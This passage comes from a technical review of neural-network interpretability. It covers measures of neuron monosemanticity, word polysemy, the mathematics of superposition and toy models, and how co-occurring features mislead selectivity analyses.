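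- Q measures how closely the groups match the labelled classes of the images.
- D measures how easy each group is to name. It is the average gap between the text label that fits a group best and the runner-up.

They compare each score with scores from randomised data. If the real score is z standard deviations above the random average, its calibrated value is 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 0.5 at chance level. The index is the product of the three calibrated values, so a neuron with no structure should score about 0.5³, or 0.125. In the last block of ResNet-50, a randomly chosen real neuron outscored a randomly chosen null one 98.7 percent of the time according to their results table, but 59.9 percent according to their text. Neurons in the last block also scored higher than those in the block before.

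Each of the three components has a problem. The randomisation for S rotates all the embeddings together, which doesn't change the distances between them. The groups should therefore be as well separated after rotation as before, apart from chance differences in how the algorithm starts, so it is hard to see how S could distinguish real data from this null. Q is high when a neuron's groups match classes, so a neuron for dogs' faces could score well if its groups were two breeds. D doesn't compare the groups with each other, so two groups that are both clearly dogs would also score well.

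The index is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 10 to 40 patches instead of 50, the new rankings of neurons correlated with the original at only 0.21 to 0.42. Changing the model that supplies the text labels gave a correlation of about 0.21 for D.

They also ran an experiment on ten high-scoring neurons, replacing the most activating patch in an image with another. A patch from the same group raised the activation, while a patch from the neuron's other group lowered it. They take this as evidence that the groups are real. But a neuron that responds strongly to both groups should respond strongly to either patch. The drop may come from a mismatch between the new patch and the rest of the image, in which case it would be weak evidence about what the groups mean.

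Newer measures still require judgement. *CBM-Bench* (2026) evaluates concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through a layer of units that are supposed to stand for concepts. One score, based on entropy, classed every model as polysemantic. The results of a visual score that its researchers preferred changed with how well separated two groups had to be to count as two. Other measures depend on a list of concept labels or an outside embedding model, and either one builds someone's categories into the measure. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither.

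### One word with several senses

A neuron that fires on the word "bank" in articles about lending and in articles about rivers responds to two unrelated meanings but only one word. If a feature is a property of the input, "the word is *bank*" is a single feature, and the neuron is monosemantic.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that standard measures count such neurons as polysemantic and wrongly attribute them to superposition. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

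| | Same sense | Different sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

Ait Hou and Hwa took sentences covering 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus with hand-labelled word senses. They ran the sentences through nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, and measured how similar the MLP neurons' activations were at the target word. In all nine models, the activations overlapped more for two uses of one word in different senses than for two synonyms.

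They summarise the result as a *lexical contribution ratio*:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

Each term is the average overlap in that condition. If a shared word adds w to the overlap, a shared meaning adds m, and the two effects add up, then R = (w − m)/(w + m). The word's share of the added overlap is w/(w + m), which equals (1 + R)/2. For example, if w is 0.4 and m is 0.1, R is 0.6, but the word accounts for 80 percent of the added overlap, not 60 percent. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87 percent to about 65 percent.

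Some of this overlap is expected, because a word enters the model as the same vector whatever its sense. Ait Hou and Hwa computed R for these input vectors as a baseline. In GPT-2, R rose slightly from 0.71 at the input to 0.74 in the first layer, then fell to 0.63 in the second. In LLaMA-2-13B the rise was larger, from 0.82 to 0.91. They conclude that the models add to the overlap already present in their input. That may be true of the first layer, but the overall pattern looks more like a network that starts with the word and gradually separates its senses.

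They then looked at single neurons. For each word, they divided the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two senses by the neuron's standard deviation. They called a neuron *sense-selective* if the result was above 2 and *sense-blind* if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. Fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective for a typical word. A simple classifier identified the sense with 91.1 percent accuracy using only sense-selective neurons, 68.9 percent using random ones, and 41.9 percent using sense-blind ones. With each of the three groups, it identified the word itself about 85 percent of the time.

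Much of that gap arises because the researchers chose the groups by how well each neuron separates the senses. In a better check, they selected neurons without using sense labels, taking those that fire reliably for one word and not for others. Of these neurons, 67.3 percent were sense-blind and only 0.1 percent were sense-selective.

The ablation test replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons per group with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

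| Neurons ablated | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific to one sense as ablating blind ones. Most of this effect comes from sense B. The effect for sense A is small, and ablating random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences by slightly more, though in the other direction. The result for sense B is better evidence that some neurons matter mainly for one sense of a word.

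In Ait Hou and Hwa's study, when a standard measure flagged a neuron as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated it shared a word, not a concept. They state that the test used only words with several senses, so this is not the share of all apparent polysemanticity that comes from shared words, though they add that over 80 percent of common English words have several senses. When they corrected the measure, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 changed category. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 clearest word-detecting neurons for each word.

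A unit that doesn't distinguish between a word's senses isn't necessarily a word detector. One example in the paper is a sparse autoencoder latent that responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fires on 47.5 percent of all inputs. The paper says that this latent encodes word form, but a unit that fires on nearly half of all inputs can't identify any particular word, and it might track something much more general.

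### Is polysemanticity only a fact about our categories?

Triangles and word forms both turned apparent mixtures into single features once someone found the right description. This invites a more general argument:

1. A unit is polysemantic only if it responds to several unrelated features.
2. Whether its inputs share one feature or have several depends on the categories used to describe them.
3. Nothing about the network makes human categories the correct ones.
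4. For any set of inputs, some possible category contains exactly that set.
5. So every unit is monosemantic under some set of categories, and calling it polysemantic only reports that it doesn't fit ours.

The example of cats and dogs supports the second step. Barez and colleagues partly support the third, because they treat interpretability to humans as a property of some concepts rather than a requirement for all of them. The fourth step is trivially true, since we could coin the word "lipboar" for anything that is either lipstick or a wild boar.

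A related argument is that whether a unit is polysemantic can depend on how the units are chosen. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe a network that stores "noun", "singular" and "animal" along three separate axes. Rewriting the network in coordinates that mix the three concepts would make each coordinate polysemantic without changing what the network computes. This argument applies to the residual stream but not to MLP neurons, because their layer has a privileged basis, as Solinsky and Pakhomov partly concede.

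The usual reply to the argument about categories is that some mixtures have no short common description. The word "lipboar" is short, but its definition still has to list both lipstick and boars, and knowing what one is doesn't help with the other. "Triangular shape", by contrast, covers windmills and dogs' ears without mentioning either, and it predicts that the neuron will fire on other triangles. So a unit is monosemantic only if the category it responds to is simpler than a list of the category's members.

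A defender of the argument can answer that simplicity also depends on language, since "lipboar" might be a basic word in some other vocabulary. That answer could work for one neuron, but a vocabulary that made every mixed neuron simple would need a new basic word for each, and learning those words would take as much effort as learning the lists they replace. The appeal to simplicity is therefore stronger for a whole network than for any single unit.

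Researchers can test a description of a neuron by using it to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a neuron's top 20 images, then asked it to pick out the five activating images from a new set of ten. Its overall accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a description that lists several things can also predict well, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that a neuron has one meaning. A researcher would have to compare how well the best short description and the best list predict new inputs.

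There is also evidence that doesn't rely on descriptions. In *PURE*, Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to a neuron's activation, using the formula

contribution of neuron i = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation and the derivative is the rate at which the upper neuron's activation Aₖ changes with it. Suppose that an upper neuron adds up two lower ones. If lipstick gives contributions of (5, 0) and a boar gives (0, 5), the upper neuron has the same activation both times but gets it from different places. For neuron 1929 the contributions did form separate clusters for lipstick and boars. This difference lies in the network's own connections and activations, and it would still be there if people had a single word for both.

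Separate sources don't prove that two features are unrelated, though. A neuron for dogs might get its input from a face detector in one picture and a tail detector in another, and most people would still say it has one meaning. The clusters show that neuron 1929 combines two different patterns, but people still have to judge whether lipstick and boars are unrelated, and few would dispute that they are.

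## How networks represent more features than they have dimensions

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is the leading explanation for neurons like the one that responds to lipstick and wild boars. A layer of m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so with more than m features, some of their directions have to overlap. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write that there is ample evidence for superposition in neural networks, although some researchers now doubt that it applies to the MLP neurons of language models.

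### Two conditions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition for a layer that stores features by addition, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. *Interference.* Every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other direction in the set, meaning that their dot product is not zero.
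2. *Recoverability.* A single decoder can estimate every feature in the set from h to within a stated tolerance.

A decoder is any procedure that turns h into estimates of the feature values. Its score for a feature is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the feature)

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, the decoder for every feature must score at least 0.95. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can reach that score, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can.

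Features can be easy to read even when their directions overlap. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. A decoder can read "cat" without interference along (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the "happy" direction. Likewise, it can read "happy" along (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to the "cat" direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make the general point in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature can have one direction for storage and another for reading. Interference is low as long as each reading direction is nearly at right angles to the storage directions of the other features.

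The cat and happy features meet both conditions, even though there are no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues, who adopt this definition in their survey, therefore also count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension. People who talk about superposition usually mean a count above one. When the count is above one, no choice of reading directions can remove all the interference, and whether the features are still readable depends on how often they are active together.

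### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, two features share a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Their directions are 1 and −1, an arrangement known as an *antipodal pair*. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
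| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel out and the input looks as if it had neither. This happens with probability p². Since the variance of each feature is p(1 − p),

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, R² is about 0.99. At 10 percent it is 0.89, and at 50 percent it is 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two features are in superposition as long as each is active on less than about 4.8 percent of inputs.

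A linear decoder does much worse. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, and half the variance of h comes from f₂, so R² is exactly ½ for any p. For p = 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the linear decoder makes these errors whenever either feature is active, while the ReLU decoder is wrong only when both are.

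Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear decoder, or *linear probe*, on a layer's activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a low probe score does not show that the feature is absent. Here, even a simple nonlinear decoder that checks whether the linear estimate of f₁ is above 0.25 would give the right answer on every input except those with both features.

Instead of sharing the dimension, a network can store f₁ exactly and drop f₂. If the decoder always outputs 0 for f₂, the total squared error is p, compared with 2p² for the antipodal pair, so sharing has the lower error when p is below ½. If the decoder outputs f₂'s average instead of 0, that threshold falls to ⅓. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error about fiftyfold.

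### Three features in a plane

Three unit vectors, each representing a feature, fit in a plane at 120° to each other, and any two have a dot product of −½. The reading along one vector is therefore its feature's value minus half the sum of the other two features' values. As before, a ReLU replaces negative readings with zero.

| Feature values | Readings | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
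| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. When two features are equally active, it recovers each at half strength, and when a weak feature is active alongside a strong one, it does not recover the weak one.

A better decoder can fix both errors. It subtracts the lowest reading from all three and divides the results by 1.5. In the third row, this turns 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6 into the correct values of 1, 0.2 and 0. The method is exact whenever at least one feature is inactive and none is negative, so h still contained much of the information that seemed lost.

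No decoder can fix the last row. The three directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same h as an input with none. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three features are red, green and blue, a dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, ⅔, ⅔) produce the same h. If every colour uses at most two of the three features, no two different colours produce the same h.

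### Fractions of a dimension

*Feature capacity* measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. For three directions at 120°, this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ for each feature. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of ½, and a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. The total can never be larger than the number of dimensions.

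Capacity describes only geometry. If two features had the same direction instead of opposite ones, each would still have a capacity of ½, because squaring removes the sign. But h would then be f₁ + f₂, so a decoder could not determine from h = 1 which feature was active.

### Why linear reading needs more dimensions

The *Welch bound* gives the smallest overlap that n directions of length one can have in m dimensions. However one arranges them, at least one pair has a dot product of absolute value

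√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more. For three directions in a plane this is exactly ½, so the 120° arrangement is the best possible. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.030, and for a million features it is still only 0.032. These are lower limits, and most arrangements have some larger overlaps. But if one accepts a small fixed amount of overlap between pairs, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

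Small overlaps between feature directions become a problem when they add up. Suppose k features are active at once and a decoder must read every feature to within an error of ε. In the worst case, all the active features shift a reading in the same direction, so each may contribute no more than about ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so getting the overlap below ε/k takes roughly k²/ε² dimensions. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows with the square of the number of active features.

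A *sparse decoder* avoids this by considering all the features together. It searches for a small set of active features that would add up to h. Once it has the right set, it can correct for their effects on each other's readings. The better decoder for three features in a plane did this by picking the nonnegative values with the smallest total among all those that could have produced h. Classical results on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is enough.

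Garg and colleagues proved that the gap exists. A linear decoder that works for every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k², even if it can use separate directions for storage and reading. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to each reading does not help much. ReLU made a large difference in the antipodal example because R² is an average over inputs and the bad combination was rare, whereas the proof requires the decoder to work for every combination.

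Linear reading also needs fewer dimensions when it only has to work with high probability, rather than for every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers n features with random directions, of which k are active and chosen independently of those directions. The active features' contributions to a reading are then a mix of positive and negative, so their sum grows like √k instead of k, and the width needed is proportional to k log n. With 100,000 features, 20 active at once, a permitted error of 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 dimensions for a 99 percent chance that all the readings are accurate enough. Garg and colleagues' construction, which covers every possible combination, needs about 88,000.

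Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar difference when features are either on or off and are read with a ReLU. A suitable arrangement in m dimensions works for almost all combinations of up to about m/log n active features, but for *all* combinations only up to about √m. It is hard to know which figure is more relevant to a language model, because features don't occur at random in real text, and if features that occur together also have similar directions, their contributions will not cancel.

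The choice of error measure also matters, because a linear decoder can read a huge number of features to within a small error and still explain almost none of their variance. For example, a feature that is 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001. If a linear reading of it is off by 0.1 on every input, the mean squared error is 0.01 and R² is about −9, much worse than guessing the average. Yet a threshold of 0.5 would correctly identify whether the feature is active on every input.

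### The toy models of 2022

These calculations show what a network *could* do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested what training produces. Earlier interpretability papers had considered superposition, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration. Because they made up the features themselves, they could check the trained network against a known answer.

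Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze n features into m dimensions and rebuild them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a vector of constants. The loss is Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i.

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 30 percent less important than the one before. A version without the ReLU always represented only the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when the features were always active. When the features were active less often, it represented additional ones along overlapping directions. As the features became sparser, the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest.

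Elhage and colleagues describe a trade-off between the benefit of representing another feature and the harm from interference. Sparsity reduces the harm because two features are seldom active together. ReLU reduces it further by removing negative interference on inactive features, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference. The first overlapping features formed antipodal pairs because interference within such a pair is negative, so ReLU can remove it when only one feature is active.

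In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features' capacities clustered at particular fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for antipodal pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms. They thought it likely that this geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

That network had no privileged basis, so it could not show what happens to individual neurons. They therefore applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the best solutions at several levels of sparsity:

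| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Other neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | None |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |

Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can thus exist in the same layer. But Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this version has a significant weakness. The task doesn't need the second ReLU, so training tends to produce networks that work around it. In a further experiment, they trained a network to compute absolute values, which does require that ReLU, and found superposition there too.

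Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model, whose best solution they could calculate exactly. The target output is a weighted sum of the squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs.

What matters in this model is the features' *kurtosis* κ, the average of xᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for sparse features. For example, a feature that is active 10 percent of the time, always with the same absolute value, has a kurtosis of 10. If κ is 3 or less, each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. If κ is above 3, then

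- a feature gets a dimension of its own if vᵢ ≥ λ,
- the network ignores it if vᵢ ≤ 2λ/(κ − 1), and
- it gets part of a dimension if vᵢ is in between.

The cut-off λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Suppose κ is 10, there are two dimensions, and four features have importances of 3, 1, 1 and 0.1. Then λ is about 1.64, and the capacities are 1, ½, ½ and 0. If the kurtosis were 3 or less, one of the two features with importance 1 would get a whole dimension and the other would get none.

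For sparse features, each additional fraction of a dimension helps less than the one before. A network therefore does better by giving two equally important features half a dimension each than by giving one the full dimension and the other none. For low-kurtosis features, the returns do not diminish, so splitting a dimension between them has no benefit.

Both models mostly used independent features, but real features often occur together. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can be useful when they do. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value and share one dimension, with h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Reading either feature back along its own direction gives (f₁ + f₂)/2. Half of this value comes from the other feature, but the result is exactly right because the two features are equal.

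Researchers tested this idea by training a network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in stretches of Wikipedia text. When the network had 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay close to "December". The presence of "December" therefore raised the network's estimate for "Christmas". This helps on typical text but would make the estimate less accurate for an article on Christmas in July.

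### From superposition to polysemantic neurons

The argument that superposition produces polysemantic neurons goes as follows:

1. A layer of m neurons represents more than m features, each along a direction.
2. If every neuron took part in representing at most one feature, the layer could represent at most m features.
3. So at least one neuron takes part in representing two or more.
4. A neuron that takes part in representing a feature responds to it.
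5. At least one neuron combines features that are unrelated.
6. So at least one neuron is polysemantic.

Step 2 is simple counting, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is less certain, because a neuron that has only 3 percent of a feature's direction may respond to that feature too weakly to notice. Step 5 is an empirical claim, but plausible. Lipstick and wild boars rarely appear in the same picture, so a network that stores them on the same neuron will seldom confuse them.

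The argument also proves only that at least one neuron is polysemantic, not that most are. A layer of 1,000 neurons could represent 1,001 features by giving 999 of them a neuron each and storing the other two as an antipodal pair on the remaining neuron.

Gated neurons could also let a layer represent twice as many features as it has neurons, if each neuron stored one feature at its positive pole and another at its negative pole. A researcher who counted each pole as a separate unit would still call every unit monosemantic. Superposition in the residual stream doesn't involve neurons, since no set of axes there is special.

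### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The reverse inference, from polysemantic neurons to superposition, is not valid either. Suppose two neurons store two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron responds equally to both features and the first responds to them with opposite signs, so neither has a single meaning. But the directions are at right angles, so a linear decoder can recover both features perfectly. This is an ordinary code with one feature per neuron, rotated by 45°, so it fails the first condition for superposition.

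In a ReLU layer such a rotation has a cost, because the ReLU would replace the −0.71 with zero. That gives training a reason to line features up with neurons, but sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. One way to multiply two numbers is to use the identity

ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

A network can represent two features, a and b, using some neurons that respond to a + b and others that respond to a − b. A researcher who varies a and b separately will find that every neuron responds to both, although there are only two features and two dimensions. One could reply that the real features are the sum and the difference, not a and b.

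Features may also be represented without directions. For example, a neuron could output 3 for legal text, 1 for recipes, 2 for text that is both, and 0 for anything else. Its activation identifies which features are present, but the value for both is 2, not the sum of the separate values, 4. The additive formula for h doesn't apply, so neither does the definition of superposition. Neural networks probably use some nonlinear codes like this, even if much of what they represent is linear.

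A more extreme possibility is that the network just memorises arbitrary codes. Ten neurons that are either on or off can give each of 1,024 names its own pattern. Each neuron is then on for 512 names that need not have anything in common. Calling each name a feature and the code superposition would not make the neurons easier to understand. Theorists use constructions like this to prove how much a network can store, often with extremely precise weights that training is unlikely to find.

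Finally, features can end up on the same neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this *incidental polysemanticity* and show that it can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Before training, the weights are random, so each feature is slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the others. A penalty on activations then makes large weights grow and small ones shrink until only that neuron represents the feature. If two features start out best aligned with the same neuron, both may stay there. Random noise in the neurons' activity can have a similar effect.

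Counting pairs of features gives an estimate of how often incidental polysemanticity occurs. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs, and the two features in a pair have the same best neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases the two weights have opposite signs, so the features form an antipodal pair and a ReLU decoder can still separate them. That gives about n²/4m polysemantic neurons, so adding neurons reduces incidental polysemanticity only slowly. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 such neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and experiments with layers in this range agreed with it well.

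These experiments showed the network one feature at a time, so training never penalized it for putting two features on the same neuron. If the features had sometimes occurred together, training would have favored separating them. Most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur in real data, but these experiments did not vary the rate of co-occurrence to measure its effect.

An accidental antipodal pair also meets both conditions in the definition of superposition, because the two directions overlap and a decoder can recover both features. Superposition usually arises from a shortage of dimensions, but here there is no shortage. Incidental polysemanticity is thus a counterexample to the claim that features share neurons only because there are too few dimensions. It differs from the rotated code, where features share neurons but their directions don't overlap.

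Barez and colleagues note that methods such as sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features in a real network doesn't prove that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A decoder that accurately recovered more features than the layer has dimensions would be stronger evidence. This is easy to check in a toy model because the researcher chose the features, but in a language model researchers first have to work out what the features are.

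## How features that occur together distort apparent selectivity

To work out which feature a unit represents, researchers usually compare its activations on inputs that differ in many ways at once. Features that occur together can mislead them in two ways. The network may have *interference*, where the unit also responds to features whose directions overlap with the one it reads. The features may also have a *correlation* in the data, so that researchers credit the unit with one feature when it responds to another that tends to appear on the same inputs. This can happen even if no two feature directions overlap.

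### Signal and cross-talk

Suppose a layer's activations h again combine features with values fⱼ and directions wⱼ, plus a residual ξ for anything the features leave out. If unit i reads along the direction vᵢ, Shi and colleagues split its reading as follows:

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ

The term with fᵢ is the *signal* from the unit's own feature, and the sum is *cross-talk* from all the others. Another feature adds to the cross-talk only if it is present and its direction overlaps with the direction the unit reads.

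For example, a chess unit might fire when its reading is above 0.5. Chess adds 1.0 to the reading, sports tournaments and Russian names add 0.3 each, and recipes subtract 0.6.

| Features present | Reading | Does the unit fire? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1.0 | Yes |
| Tournament | 0.3 | No |
| Russian names | 0.3 | No |
| Recipe | −0.6 | No |
| Tournament and Russian names | 0.6 | Yes |
| Chess and recipe | 0.4 | No |

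A researcher who tested one feature at a time would see only the first four rows and conclude that the unit is perfectly selective for chess. But the unit also fires on a report about Russian players at a tennis tournament and does not fire on a recipe for a chessboard cake. No threshold would fix both errors, because the reading is higher for the tennis report (0.6) than for the cake recipe (0.4).

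How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose chess appears in 1 percent of texts, tournaments and Russian names each appear in 5 percent, all three are independent, and there are no recipes. Tournaments and Russian names then occur together in 0.25 percent of texts, and the unit's precision for chess is about 80 percent. If half of the texts about tournaments contained Russian names, the precision would fall to about 29 percent, even though the unit would be the same.

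Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, build this dependence into a measure. For two features, they define

effective interference = overlap × co-activation frequency × joint strength

The overlap is the dot product of the two directions. The co-activation frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and the joint strength is the average product of their values on those inputs. If two features are never active together, their effective interference is zero, no matter how much their directions overlap.

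Because the measure is an average, it can give frequent, weak interference the same score as rare, strong interference. With an overlap of 0.3, two features that are active together on 10 percent of inputs with a joint strength of 1 have an effective interference of 0.03. So do two features that are active together on 0.1 percent of inputs with a joint strength of 100. In a unit with a threshold, the frequent, weak interference might never matter, while the rare, strong interference could cause an error every time it occurs.

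### Why sparsity helps less on busy inputs

Sparsity makes interference rare on average. *Toy Models of Superposition* splits the network's loss according to how many features are active. With 20 independent features that are each active on 1 percent of inputs, about 82 percent of inputs have no active feature, 17 percent have one, and 1.7 percent have two or more. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on inputs with a single active feature, where a ReLU removes negative interference so that it adds nothing to the loss. When more features are active, their interference can add up, and it also distorts the readings of the features that are present. Testing one feature at a time therefore checks a network under the conditions where superposition works best.

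However, an input can have many active features even when each feature is rarely active. If a layer represents 1,000 independent features that are each active on 1 percent of inputs, an input has ten active features on average, and more than 99.9 percent of inputs have at least two.

Some inputs also contain far more features than others. Suppose 20 unrelated features each add 0.3 to the chess unit's reading, so that any two of them make it fire. If each is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the rest, the unit fires wrongly on about 1.7 percent of chess-free inputs. Now suppose 2 percent of inputs are long, varied documents, and each feature is active on 20 percent of these and 0.6 percent of all other inputs. Each feature's overall frequency is still about 1 percent, but the unit now fires wrongly on 93 percent of the long documents, which account for about three quarters of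 the false firings. A test that used only short sentences on one topic would miss most of these false firings.

Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a frequent feature collides with other features on many inputs, so the same overlap does more harm than it would for a rare feature.

A network can partly compensate for cross-talk by subtracting a constant from each reading. Costa and Tolooshams show that, in a simple type of sparse autoencoder, such a constant can cancel the average cross-talk over the inputs where a latent is active, but generally not the cross-talk on each input. For example, if the average is 0.1, subtracting 0.1 still leaves 0.5 on an input where the cross-talk is 0.6.

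### When the data point to the wrong feature

Correlation can produce a convincing but false result even without any cross-talk. Suppose that 10 percent of texts are in French (feature A), and that accented letters (feature B) appear in 80 percent of the French texts and 2 percent of the others. A unit fires whenever a text has accented letters and at no other time. In a collection of 10,000 texts, this gives:

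| | Accented letters | No accented letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 800 texts, fires on all | 200 texts, fires on none |
| Other languages | 180 texts, fires on all | 8,820 texts, fires on none |

A researcher who labelled the texts only by language would think this unit was a French detector. If the unit outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its average activation is 0.80 on French texts and 0.02 on the rest, so its class selectivity index for French is 0.78/0.82, or 0.95. Of its 980 firings, 800 are on French texts, so its precision is about 82 percent.

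Splitting the texts by both features exposes the mistake. A unit's *conditional selectivity* for A is its selectivity among inputs that all have B, or among inputs that all lack it. Among texts with accented letters, the unit fires on every text, French or not, so its index for French is 0. Among texts without accented letters, it never fires. Within both languages, its index for accented letters is 1.

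The 200 French texts without accented letters and the 180 other texts with them provide the evidence that separates the two explanations. These 380 texts are only 3.8 percent of the collection, so a sample of 100 texts would contain about four. A comparison of typical French prose with typical English prose might include none.

This check also works only if the researcher thinks of the right second feature. Splitting the texts by length, for example, would probably leave the index for French high. Accented letters could also be a stand-in, because the unit might respond to any character that isn't on an English keyboard. To test that, the researcher would need texts with other such characters but no accents.

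### Features that always occur together

If every French text had accented letters and no other text did, the labels "French" and "has accented letters" would apply to exactly the same texts, and every measure of selectivity would give both labels the same score. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because distinguishing the labels requires French texts without accented letters or non-French texts with them.

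The same problem affects attempts to find the features' directions. If A and B always have the same value f, together they add f(w_A + w_B) to the activations, so only the sum of the two directions can be recovered from the data. A sum of (1, 1) could come from (1, 0) and (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), or infinitely many other pairs. Zhao concludes that, without further assumptions, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate features that always co-occur. This limitation applies to sparse autoencoders.

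If features A and B always appear together but vary separately in strength, a researcher could still use the data to check whether the unit's activation rises with the strength of A or of B. For features that are only present or absent, distinguishing them requires inputs from outside the dataset, such as French text with the accents removed.

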